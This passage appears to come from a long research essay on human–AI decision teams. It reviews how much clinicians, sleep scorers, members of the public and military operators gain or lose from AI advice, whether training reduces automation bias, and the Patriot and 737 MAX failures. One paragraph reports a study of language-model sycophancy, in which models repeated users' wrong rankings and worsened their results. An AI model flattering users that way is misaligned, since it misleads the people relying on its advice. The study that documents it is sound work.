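Recent research often finds that AI helps less experienced doctors most, but there are many exceptions. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review from May 2026, concludes that trainees and non-specialists generally gain the most from AI help in finding broken bones, which narrows their gap with experts but doesn't close it. A meta-analysis from September 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, also found that junior doctors using AI were less accurate than senior doctors using it, after adjustment for the type of scan.

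In Singapore, the middle group gained most. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025) reports the share of cancers that radiologists found with and without AI:

| Radiologists | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| Senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% |
| Consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% |

The consultants' gain could be due to chance. Senior residents started slightly below the juniors and improved almost twice as much, so a hospital that gave the AI only to its newest staff would have missed the group that benefited most.

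Two other studies depart further from the usual pattern. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) found an increase of 42.6 points among emergency medicine specialists on subtle cases of collapsed lung. These doctors were experienced, but reading X-rays is only part of their job. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of AI for three-dimensional mammograms, found no significant improvement for either junior or senior radiologists.

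### Eight sleep scorers

An average of zero can hide large changes in how people work. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested eight professionals who mark arousals, brief disturbances of sleep, on overnight recordings. All had at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics, and more than half had over ten. They marked parts of two recordings alone and then revised their marks using AI suggestions.

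The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines the share of true events a scorer finds with the share of the scorer's marks that are correct. A perfect score is 1. They used two answer keys. One was a consensus built from the participants' unaided marks and the original clinical marks. The other was the clinical marks alone, which came from the dataset used to train the AI.

| Scorer | Consensus: alone | Consensus: with AI | Clinical marks: alone | Clinical marks: with AI |
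|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Measured against the consensus, three scorers improved with the AI, four got worse and one stayed the same. Their unaided scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.70, so the choice of scorer mattered far more than whether the scorer had the AI. Measured against the clinical marks, all eight improved, by 0.02 to 0.32, and their scores became more alike. The AI seems to have led people to mark recordings the way its training data was marked, which is an improvement only if that way is right. The consensus probably favours the unaided work slightly, because the researchers built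 it partly from that work.

Scorer 5's result stayed at 0.39 with the AI, but the scorer's behaviour changed considerably. Scorer 5 made 311 marks instead of 212, missed one true event instead of 20, and made 236 false marks instead of 156. In another session, the same scorer looked only at the places the AI had highlighted. Scorer 8, who had been cautious, went from 48 marks to 132 and improved on both answer keys. Years of experience would not have distinguished these two people from the scorers who changed little.

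Disagreement about the right answers also makes it hard to know how much bad advice people received. In *World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025), 16 sleep technologists classified sleep stages with recommendations that the researchers designed to be wrong 20% of the time. But 32% of the recommendations for one type of recording and 42% for the other were wrong when judged by the technologists' majority vote, because the expert who supplied them often disagreed with the majority. Correct recommendations still raised accuracy, and incorrect ones lowered it.

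### Members of the public

The widest gap between a standalone score and a team score comes from people with no medical training. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or treat the problem at home. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

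Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. In their conversations with the models, users often left out important symptoms and did not always take up correct suggestions.

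The models date from 2024, and today's are much stronger. But the older models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full description, so more medical knowledge could add little on that measure. A newer model would have to help people in other ways, perhaps by asking about symptoms they forgot to mention.

Lack of expertise can't account for the whole gap, because the task was also different. The dermatologists and radiologists in the imaging studies received advice about an image the AI had already processed, while these participants had to describe the problem themselves. A doctor typing the same incomplete description might also have received poor advice, though a doctor would be more likely to know which details mattered. In the formula for team accuracy, p differed with and without an operator because the operator supplied the input. A tester therefore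 can't calculate this kind of team's accuracy from a standalone score, even with good estimates of how often people accept advice.

### Gains and harms in the same people

If beginners gain most from good advice and are also worst at catching bad advice, whether they should have the system depends on how common each kind of advice is. Most studies measure only one of these effects. The Singapore study reports gains but doesn't isolate wrong advice, while the two breast-imaging experiments with deliberately wrong advice had no unaided readings.

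Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans, once with a commercial AI and once without, looking for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). The AI raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans.

| Radiologists (three in each group) | Aneurysms found: alone | Aneurysms found: with AI | False-alarm sites rated certainly clear: alone | False-alarm sites rated certainly clear: with AI |
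|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 69% | 100% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 97% | 97% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 94% | 97% | 63% | 63% |

The inexperienced readers had by far the largest gain and the largest harm. They also correctly cleared fewer healthy patients with the AI (66%) than without it (81%), though this could be chance because there were so few readings.

The balance would be different in an ordinary clinic. About 2% of people have an aneurysm, so 1,000 patients would include about 20. On these figures, inexperienced readers with the AI would find about six more of them. In the experiment, the AI gave a false alarm for every healthy patient. If it falsely flagged only 100 of the clinic's 980 healthy patients, a 15-point fall in the share of them correctly cleared would mean about 15 more people wrongly suspected of having an aneurysm. That might be worthwhile,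 since a missed aneurysm can kill, but the balance depends on the AI's false alarm rate as much as on the readers.

Readers followed the AI for reasons besides skill. Two radiologists told the researchers that legal risk would make them feel obliged to order a follow-up for anything the AI flagged, even if they doubted it.

The skin cancer experiment also measured both the benefits and harms of AI advice, but its results are less clear-cut because faulty advice misled every group. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared individual physicians instead of experience levels. With AI help, each physician corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initially wrong diagnoses. Physicians sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, but for every senior physician the corrections outweighed the new mistakes.

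In many settings, people make more errors by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, the AI was right and disagreed with the person in about 21% of cases, and people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. It was wrong and disagreed in about 13% of cases, and people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. People therefore made errors by ignoring good advice in about 14% of all cases and by accepting bad advice in about 3%. The aneurysm readers may have been easier to mislead partly because they were told to look at the AI's marks before the scan, so they had not yet formed their own opinion.

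Experts are particularly likely to ignore good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which professional forecasters used algorithmic advice less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. A tester who inserts only wrong advice would credit those forecasters for their scepticism and miss the accuracy they lose by ignoring good advice.

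### Job titles, years of experience and direct measurement

Job titles are an unreliable measure of experience, let alone of how someone uses advice. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, an October 2026 meta-analysis of AI for finding lung nodules, reports an apparent gain of 17.4 points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. It advises against concluding that juniors benefit more, because studies defined "junior" differently and only one gave results for senior readers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), a review of 23 studies, many of the groups meant to represent a level of experience contained only one person.

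The evidence conflicts on whether previous experience with AI affects how much operators benefit from it. Experience didn't predict who benefited in Yu and colleagues' chest X-ray study. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), AI help lowered accuracy by 12 points among 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, and by 9 points among 78 who had. When the AI withheld its advice on some cases, those who had used a tool recovered all 9 points, while the others recovered only 3. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as where they worked, so the comparison doesn't show that using the tools made clinicians better at handling advice.

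Experience is still worth recording, because the least experienced radiologists were consistently the easiest to mislead in the studies with deliberately wrong or false-alarm advice. A tester who recruits only senior staff will probably underestimate the risk of operators being misled. Experience is much less useful for predicting who will gain from the system overall, and even less useful for predicting what a particular person will do. Testers should therefore use it to make sure the sample includes both beginners and experts, and then measure how those people respond to right and wrong advice.

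A short test measures skill at the task better than a job title does. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) grouped 41 participants by their first scores on introductory exercises, before the main experiment began. Because the exercises were separate from the experiment, luck in those scores would not carry over into the measured benefit.

Yu and colleagues go further and suggest measuring each radiologist's own response to an AI before deciding whether to give it to them. Doing this well would require many test cases per person. If someone accepts half of all wrong advice, 12 seeded errors would measure that rate only to within about plus or minus 28 percentage points, and narrowing the margin to 10 points would take nearly 100. A tester can more realistically measure groups, since the standard error formula favours many operators with a moderate number of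 cases each. An agency could compare new and experienced inspectors on the seeded errors and use individual results only to identify extreme behaviour, such as an inspector who, like scorer 5, stops looking outside the boxes the software draws.

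## Whether training changes how people use AI advice

If an agency finds that an inspector no longer looks outside the boxes the software draws, it will probably send that person on a training course. The evidence usually cited for such courses is a trial in which doctors with no training in using a very capable model gained almost nothing from it.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from the end of 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases taken from real patients. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their normal references, while the others had only the references. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing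 who had used GPT-4.

The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and, after adjustment, scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (2 to 30).

One possible reason is that the physicians didn't know how to prompt GPT-4 well. The researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, but the physicians wrote their own without training. Goh and colleagues suggest that such training might help. Their data are only weak evidence for this. Physicians who used language models more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it (−7 to 16), while for the rest the difference was −0.5 points (−8 to 7). These ranges overlap so much that experience may have made no difference.

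Results also depended on the task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial of 92 physicians that began at the same three institutions one day after the diagnostic trial. The physicians answered open-ended questions about managing patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. A tester who ran only one of these trials could have reached the wrong conclusion about whether physicians needed training to benefit from GPT-4.

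### Three trials led from Lahore

Three later trials, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), used doctors in Pakistan who had all received AI training.

The first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, randomly assigned 60 doctors to work with or without a language model, and 58 finished. Those with the model scored 71.4% on average and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it (5.5 to 17.5). According to LUMS, the model was GPT-4o, and the doctors' 20 hours of training covered how to recognise its mistakes. The doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and contextual details that it seems to have missed.

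The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how well doctors handled wrong advice after a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. The 44 doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult ready-made recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7).

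That average understates the harm because it includes the three cases in which the advice was sound. If the errors affected only the other three cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on those. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the other participants were unaffected, the loss among those who consulted it was closer to 40 points.

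*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a nudge, a small change in how the screen presents information, could reduce this effect. In the trial, 72 AI-trained doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with seeded errors in three. According to its listing on the recruitment site DecenTrialz, the trial required at least ten hours of structured training on ChatGPT or a similar model. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than those without it.

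The traffic light flags recommendations for doctors to check but doesn't teach them how to judge one, so it is closer to a second opinion than to training. It may also work less well outside the trial, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted but may make the same errors ChatGPT makes on its own. The doctors saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

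### What the Lahore trials leave open

In the first trial, trained doctors did much better with a language model than without one. No untrained doctors used the model, so the trial doesn't show that the training was responsible. Its abstract nevertheless concludes that the result underscores "the critical need for AI education". *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* similarly cites recent work as suggesting that doctors may benefit more when they also have AI literacy training. Training may increase the benefit, but these trials are not evidence that it does.

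Comparing the Lahore doctors with the untrained physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the country, the doctors, the model and the time limit also differed. Doctors without a model scored 42.6% in Pakistan, against a median of 74% in the United States, so the model had much more room to improve scores in Pakistan.

Low starting scores don't explain everything, however. The Pakistani doctors closed about 70% of the gap between unaided doctors and the model alone, while the American physicians closed about an eighth of it. Training might explain the difference, but doctors who find the cases hard also have good reason to accept more of the model's answers, whether or not they have been trained.

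The second trial, like the first, had no untrained group for comparison. Trained doctors scored 14 points lower when the AI's advice contained deliberate errors. Untrained doctors might have lost 25 points, which would mean the course helped a lot, or the same 14, which would mean it didn't help. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

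The study's preregistered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), required every doctor to complete the training before being tested, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The researchers could easily have added one by testing a random half of the doctors before the course and the other half after it. Everyone would still have had the training, and the difference between the halves would have measured its effect.

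### Practice with the system's failures

Some older experiments on industrial process control compared different kinds of training. In these experiments, an operator watches a simulated plant while an automated aid diagnoses faults and recommends what to do. A 2008 laboratory experiment with 24 participants tested training that exposed people to rare failures of the aid. Afterwards, they checked its recommendations more thoroughly, though still not completely. This is tool training, because people learn how one particular system goes wrong.

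In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people need to experience an aid's failures in training or only to be told about them. Some of the 24 participants worked through faults that the aid failed to report, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who experienced the misses later relied less on the alarm and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and accepted wrong ones about as often.

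The practice therefore seems to have worked only for the kind of failure it covered. Inspectors who practise on photographs with unboxed towers might learn to search the whole picture but still accept boxed smokestacks, so a course would need examples of both errors. However, the experiment had only 24 people and could easily have missed a modest improvement in how they handled wrong diagnoses.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people used an aid before it failed and whether they were seeing its first or second failure. The failures affected people more than the periods of reliable operation did. This is encouraging for trainers, who can show inspectors a few well-chosen mistakes in an afternoon but can't reproduce months of use.

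### Caution and discernment

Checking more is not the same as judging better. A course full of failures might only lower people's trust across the board.

*Beyond AI advice* uses signal detection theory, with right advice as the signal, to measure how well people tell right advice from wrong (d′) separately from how willing they are to accept advice in general. Training could change either one.

The difference matters a great deal for accuracy. In the earlier invented example, the algorithm was right 85% of the time and inspectors working alone 70% of the time. Two possible second days of training could each cut their acceptance of wrong advice from 75% to 40%:

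| Training | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 90% | 75% | 85.1% |
| Second day makes inspectors more discerning | 95% | 40% | 90.0% |
| Second day only makes them more cautious | 64% | 40% | 82.1% |

In the last row, d′ stays at its original value. Those inspectors catch as many seeded errors as the discerning ones, yet the team does worse than it did before the second day. A tester who scored the course only on seeded errors would give both versions the same score.

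Helping people tell right advice from wrong seems harder than making them more cautious about advice in general. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Across the whole experiment, people accepted about 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice. Richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell when it was right. The experiment varied the display, not the training, but a training course could have the same limitation.

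### AI literacy courses

Puppart and Aru (2025) found a similar result for AI literacy training in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned some high-school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The text did not significantly reduce how often students adopted wrong recommendations, but it led them to ignore more of the right ones. Reading about a system's limits teaches much less than practising on its mistakes, so the result is evidence against short, general warnings, not against all training.

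*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) cites that result but reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. The two findings are compatible, because a student could get better at deciding when to consult a model without getting better at spotting its errors.

With a chatbot, training can also change the advice itself. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. The model repeated users' mistakes in its answers, which made both the advice and the users' final results worse. A lesson in AI literacy and prompting significantly improved the advice, because the model copied users' wrong rankings less often, but it did not stop users' errors from spreading. In the formula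 for team accuracy, the lesson raised p, the accuracy of the advice. Training could not do this for the cooling tower software, because it draws the same boxes for every user.

Many training programmes still have no untrained comparison group. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's limits and then a practice case with a chatbot. Diagnostic accuracy rose for 65 students after they used the chatbot and fell for 26. Every student had the lecture, so these figures can't show whether it helped. Students whose accuracy changed, in either direction, rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. Testers therefore can't tell whether a course worked by asking trainees how much the AI influenced them.

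### AI knowledge and national security decisions

A little knowledge of AI may make people more willing to follow its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked them to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After answering, most saw a recommendation from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the adviser, whether it was described as extensively tested, and whether its recommendation was right.

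Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. This rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know just enough to think they understand AI. If they are right, a short AI literacy course could move complete beginners towards the peak and make them more likely to follow wrong advice.

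The survey can't establish whether training changes how people use AI advice, because the researchers measured people's background rather than assigning it. People who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many other ways, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The curve also combines changes towards right and wrong advice, so it shows how willing people were to change their minds but gives little evidence of how well they told good advice from bad.

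Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who receive some education in AI. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong recommendations in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

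The cadets were also much better at the task. They correctly identified 77% of aircraft in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, barely better than guessing. Even after adjustment for practice scores and AI background, the cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice (8.3% against 18.2%). But AI background made no significant difference, which weakens the idea that learning about AI protected them.

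Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice equally often, in 44% to 45% of rounds, and infer that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice doesn't make them more willing to accept right advice. That inference may rest on a miscount. They describe these figures as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and they count 1,592 such rounds. But 702 people had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which gives only about 1,560 AI rounds in total. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which people already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer. If so, the figures don't measure under-reliance, and the experiment doesn't show whether cadets are better or worse than the public at using right advice.

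Researchers have similarly debated whether inexperience explains poor results when programmers use AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced software developers in early 2025. According to the summary in *IACDM* (2026), 16 developers completed 246 tasks and were 19% slower when they could use AI, although they had expected to be 24% faster. One explanation was that they lacked practice with Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial. METR's own analysis, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), found a similar slowdown among developers who had used Cursor before, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. A short learning period is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the developers may still have lacked skills that take hundreds of hours to acquire. In a February 2026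 update, METR reported signs that AI was now speeding developers up, but it considered the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The tools had also improved by then, so the update can't show whether lack of practice caused the earlier slowdown.

### The argument for changing the workflow

Governments often treat training as the main protection against automation bias. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that asks states to train personnel well enough to reduce the risk. Others argue that people will still follow some wrong advice however well they are trained, so an organisation should arrange the work to catch the resulting errors.

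The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives the strongest support for this view. It found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Training does have some effect, since practice with missed faults reduced errors of omission, but no course in these experiments came close to eliminating the problem. The doctors in the second Lahore trial had completed 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still lowered their scores by perhaps 28 points on the affected cases. An organisation that must keep such errors rare can't rely on a similar course alone.

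One alternative is to stop showing people the advice before they decide. *Beyond AI advice* evaluates a method called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, decides. For the safeguards agency, an inspector would search the photograph without boxes while the software searched it separately, and a second inspector would look only at the photographs on which they disagreed.

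The researchers tested this on the paper's ten datasets, which contain more than 41,000 human judgements. They calculated the answers the tree would have produced from people's unaided answers and the AI's. On average, the tree was right 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice (3.7 to 5.3). It did better in all ten datasets, though by only 0.2 points in one.

Most of the improvement came from cases in which the first person was wrong and the AI was right. In such cases in these datasets, people who saw the AI's answer adopted it only about a third of the time, whereas the second person in the tree agreed with the AI 71% of the time.

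However, the tree was worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw the AI's advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, but the second person in the tree backed the first only 47% of the time. Overall, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The tree was more accurate across all cases because the AI was right in 77% of them. If those two differences stayed the same, the tree would be more accurate whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time.

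The tree is therefore an odd choice for anyone worried mainly about automation bias. It improves overall accuracy by helping people make better use of the AI's correct answers, but they also accept more of its errors. An agency that thinks wrongly accusing a power station is far worse than missing one might prefer a different design.

### Whether the workflow removes dependence on the operator

Some advocates of workflow design hope that a good process will make it matter less who the operator is. *Beyond AI advice* tested this by dividing people into three groups by their unaided accuracy. The tree beat AI advice by 8 points when the first person was a low performer, 3.2 points when they were a middle performer and 1.9 points when they were a high performer, averaged over all possible second people. It therefore helped low performers most and narrowed the gap between them and their colleagues.

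But the gain depended heavily on who settled the disagreements. The table shows how many percentage points more or less accurate the tree was than the same first person with AI advice:

| First person | Low-performing tiebreaker | Middling tiebreaker | High-performing tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performer | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middling performer | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| High performer | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

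The choice of tiebreaker changed a low performer's result by 18 points. Every group would have done better with ordinary AI advice than with a weak tiebreaker.

A formula shows why. Let p be the AI's accuracy and h the accuracy of each person working alone. If everyone's mistakes are independent, then:

accuracy of the tree = hp + h²(1 − p) + (1 − h)ph

The first term covers cases that the first person and the AI both get right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the AI and the second person are right. The rates at which people accept right and wrong advice don't appear, because nobody receives any advice. With the tree, people don't need to use advice well, but every term depends on h, their skill at the task itself.

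This changes which training is worth buying. The earlier example compared a second day spent on recognising towers, which raised inspectors' unaided accuracy from 70% to 80%, with one spent on the software's errors, which improved only their use of its advice. With the same algorithm, the results would be:

| Course | Accuracy with AI advice | Accuracy in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 85.1% | 84.7% |
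| One day plus tower recognition | 86.3% | 91.2% |
| One day plus the software's errors | 90.0% | 84.7% |

An agency that shows inspectors the boxes should teach them about the software's errors. If it adopts the tree, it should teach them to recognise towers instead, because learning about the software's errors no longer helps. An agency that changed its workflow but not its training course could lose accuracy.

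These figures overstate how well the tree works, because people's and AI's mistakes are not really independent. A photograph that the software misreads, perhaps because of fog, will often mislead both inspectors too. That would help explain why the second person in the real datasets rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time.

The tree also depends on people being able to do the task. In one dataset, unaided people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 51% of the time, and the AI did so 87% of the time. The tree still beat plain AI advice, but it did worse than three versions that added explanations or similar information. When people do little better than chance, having them guess again is a poor way to settle a disagreement with the AI, and they would be right more often if they accepted more of its answers.

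Nobody in these datasets worked as part of a tree, and people might behave differently if they did. A first inspector who knows that a colleague will review some of the photographs might take less care. A second inspector would know that every photograph they receive is disputed, and so probably hard.

The extra labour also makes the comparison with advice uneven. The tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas the people with AI advice worked alone. Some of the tree's advantage may come from having two people, and a fairer test would give the advised person a colleague to consult. The first inspector also has to search every photograph without boxes, which loses the time the software was supposed to save. Keeping people's judgement separate from the AI's might at least help preserve their skills, but a battle manager with seconds to choose a weapon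 may have no time to consult anyone.

The Lahore traffic light depends on its users in a different way, because doctors have to notice it and believe it. A doctor who trusts ChatGPT too much may also trust a green light too much. The operator abilities that testers have to measure therefore depend on the workflow. For the traffic light, testers should include some misleading signals and count how many doctors follow them. For the tree, they should measure inspectors' unaided accuracy and record who settles disagreements. If the agency tests with its best inspectors as tiebreakers, the result won't apply on days when less skilled colleagues fill in for them.

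## Whether test results hold once a system is in service

The changes that follow a test are often larger than a less skilled tiebreaker filling in for a day. An agency may give the software to people unlike those in the test, shorten the training course, or install a new version. Even the inspectors who took part may come to trust the software more and practise their own skills less.

Two of the best-documented failures of this kind are the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. Both involved an older kind of automation than modern AI, and in both, engineers relied on operators to handle the system's errors without properly checking whether they could.

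### Patriot crews in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and launches interceptors. The crew must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it. Automatic mode goes beyond decision support, but the crew still has to notice when the software misclassifies something.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that earlier operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. The Army assumed that operators would make up for this, but testers never checked whether they did. Developers never fully corrected the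 fault, and crews did not learn about it in training.

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot missile system since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes how the crews changed after the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army used less experienced people and gave them less training. Instructors concentrated on routine drills and taught crews to trust the system without question. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had atrophied.

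Crews also had little time to decide, though accounts differ on how much. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the Tornado inquiry, the crew had about a minute. The summary concludes that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Hawley puts the time at under ten seconds. Training the crew to question the classification might well have saved the aircraft if they had a minute, but it would probably have helped much less if they had only ten seconds.

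After the first shooting, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. The second shooting began when radar interference caused a false report of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired and its interceptor hit the F/A-18. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know about the setting or forgot it under pressure. Nobody could have tested crews on the standby procedure before the war, because commanders invented it during the fighting.

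Training explains only part of these losses. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The electronic equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, air defence units shared too little information, and Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. This way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot faced nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

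The imbalance affects how often an alert is wrong. Suppose the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000. It would raise about four false missile alerts alongside the nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its missile alerts would be wrong. In a large missile attack with few friendly aircraft in the air, the same software's missile alerts would hardly ever be wrong, and it would be sensible to trust them.

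The British inquiry also found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed their rules of engagement. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, and the key factors in the inquiry included training, the rules themselves and the software's classification criteria. A better-trained crew with the same rules might still have fired. Hawley had some stake in a human-factors explanation because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but both official reviews also found that crews had learned to trust the system too much.

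In 2005 and 2006, the Army prepared and tested a software update meant to correct many of the faults from Iraq. Hawley reports that the test unit completed its training events without reaching the required level of performance, and that it still mistakenly attacked friendly aircraft far too often. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the update than the existing standard provided. An update can therefore leave crews undertrained even if their course stays the same.

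By 2017, the Army had added practice on incidents like those in Iraq and taught crews how to query the system's classifications. But Hawley observed that courses were not much longer and that people still left the job before they became proficient. Crews continued to make similar mistakes in tests, especially when events departed from the script. This fits the process-control experiments, in which practice helped operators mainly with the kinds of failure they had practiced.

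### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

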